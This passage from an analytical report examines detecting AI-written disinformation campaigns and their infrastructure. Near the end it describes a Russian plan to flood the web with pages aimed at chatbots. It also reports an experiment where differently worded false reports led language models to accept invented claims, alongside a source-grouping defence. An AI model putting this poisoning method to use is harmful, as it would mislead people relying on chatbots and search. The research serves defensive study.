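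Even when all the assumptions hold, the test detects heavy AI use, not whether the articles are false. A local paper full of accurate machine-written summaries would cross the threshold, and DC Weekly probably wouldn't have crossed it before it started using a language model.

### Evidence outside the text

Anyone can look up when a web address was registered and through which company, although a privacy service often hides the owner's name. Hanley and colleagues combined these records with timing. Their program estimated which sites copied from which based on the order in which they published each story. It found a group of 338 sites, all run by the company Metric Media, with names like those of local newspapers. Registration records showed that all 338 used the same registrar. These sites mostly repeated the same text, so this example doesn't test the method on rewritten stories, but the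 timing and registration checks don't depend on wording.

A site's registration records exist before it has published anything. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained a classifier on 33 features of a site's address, security certificate and hosting, such as whether the address contained a word like "herald" and how long ago it was registered. On about 1,650 sites, split evenly between disinformation, authentic news and other subjects, the classifier's AUROC for disinformation was 0.95. They then ran it on about 1.3 million sites over five days and checked 100 of the sites it had labelled disinformation. Only 5 of the 100 were disinformation sites.

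The researchers considered this good enough to be useful, because a person can dismiss most false alarms quickly, and the trial uncovered two disinformation sites that nobody had reported. However, the classifier is old, and they noted a possible shortcut in its training data, where all the news sites were still running but only about a third of the disinformation sites were.

Hosting companies can see who rents their servers and can shut a site down. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, leaked documents from a Russian contractor describe plans for sites that look like Wikipedia. The contractor built at least three, which the hosting provider later blocked.

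Social media companies can best see which accounts amplify one another, because they hold login data as well as posts. Outside researchers have only public data. Two of the standard methods, which *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) uses for comparison, look for accounts that repost the same items and accounts that are active at the same times. Honest users do both, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes can synchronise people who have never been in contact. On the Telegram channels in the test with planted campaigns, one in ten genuine forwards came within about two minutes of the original post, so speed alone is weak evidence.

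AI companies' records of what users ask for are another source of evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations the company had disrupted. One was Russian and included a supposed research platform, and the other was Iranian and used invented journalists to plant articles. People outside OpenAI could not have assembled the same evidence from the published articles, and they cannot easily check it.

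Campaigns that run open-weight models themselves leave no such records, and Icard and colleagues found evidence that CopyCop did this for its French articles. A test in which several models reworded the articles supported Recorded Future's earlier attribution to the Llama 3 family and suggested that models from the French company Mistral were also involved.

When records are missing, operators' mistakes can provide some evidence. On 50 of the 84 French sites, at least one article contained apparent leftovers from a language model, such as comments on how well the article met its instructions. Icard and colleagues used another language model to find these leftovers, and some are doubtful. For example, one is an English invitation to subscribe for new posts by email, which looks more like standard website text. Operators could remove such leftovers by reading articles before publishing them,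 so this evidence may not last.

### Whether text or reach is the bottleneck

Researchers disagree about how much difference cheap, credible text makes. Antonakaki and Ioannidis make one of the strongest recent cases that it will overwhelm detection. They argue that language models have cut the cost of fluent political text to almost nothing, and that a campaign can avoid the older detectors at no extra cost. Comparing meaning still works, but only because real channels differ so much from one another. They simulated Telegram with channels run by a language model to see what would happen if channels were more alike. The typical simulated channel was about 40 times as similar to others as the typical real channel, and the AUROC for comparing meaning fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. They warn that real platforms could become more like the simulation as honest users write more of their posts with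 models.

The warning is plausible, but the simulation exaggerates the effect. One model wrote for every channel, and all the channels reacted to the same agency reports, whereas real users use different models and have different interests. The simulated campaigns also hid their messages among more cover posts than campaigns did in the test on real data.

The opposing view is that writing the text was never the hard part, and that a false story does little harm until it reaches people who trust its source. Hanley and colleagues cite research showing that the vast majority of people don't visit fringe websites or regularly see misinformation on social media. Their estimates suggest that a fringe story matters most when a bigger outlet picks it up. About 10 per cent of all the stories that reliable sites took from elsewhere came from unreliable sites, but the share was 44 per cent for stories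 published mostly by unreliable sites. The method infers copying from timing, so some of the reliable sites counted as copying may have noticed the same event independently.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt describes a recent case of a Russia-linked institute built with ChatGPT, apparently the International Burke Institute mentioned earlier. It listed real experts who had never agreed to take part, but the operation's posts reached few people. Brandt still regards the infrastructure as an advance, which seems reasonable because an operator can reuse a convincing institute.

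For stories aimed directly at human readers, the evidence so far suggests that reach is the main constraint. Posts linking to Doppelganger's articles drew hardly any views, while the fake Euronews clip drew millions. But an operator who can produce text cheaply can make more attempts. If each false story had a one in 1,000 chance of catching on, ten stories would have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success, and 2,000 stories would have about an 86 per cent chance. Language models can also help with reach itself. Wei and colleagues say attackers can use them to produce comments, personas and fake engagement. They want researchers to measure risk across the whole system instead of a detector's accuracy on single texts.

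Volume matters even more when software processes the articles before people see them. The Russian contractor's plans included about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany to influence search results and chatbots. Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told Bloomberg that the Russian approach is to break search engines by filling the space with pages that refer to one another.

Metales and colleagues tested whether repeating a claim makes language models more likely to accept it. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, each with one or more supporting reports. The table shows the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

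| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, accepted every false claim when three reports worded it differently, but only 76 per cent when the reports were identical. A rewritten story could therefore be more useful to a campaign than a copied one, even if no person reads it. When given the note about the shared source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the false claims, but it rejected the true ones too. All four models are well behind the current best, and newer ones may handle repeated reports better. The claims were also about people who don't exist, so the models had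 no other evidence to use.

Grouping articles that come from the same original before a model reads them helps it reject false claims. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into about 15,000 real news articles, grouped the reports using the tests for copied text and shared names, and showed phi4 only the earliest report from each group. The share of false claims it accepted fell from between 57 and 67 per cent to 9 per cent for copies and 14 per cent for rewrites, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. For rewrites that also contained invented details, it still accepted 34 per cent of false claims. The method can't help when several outlets agree on a false story and each writes its own version, because the reports then look independent.
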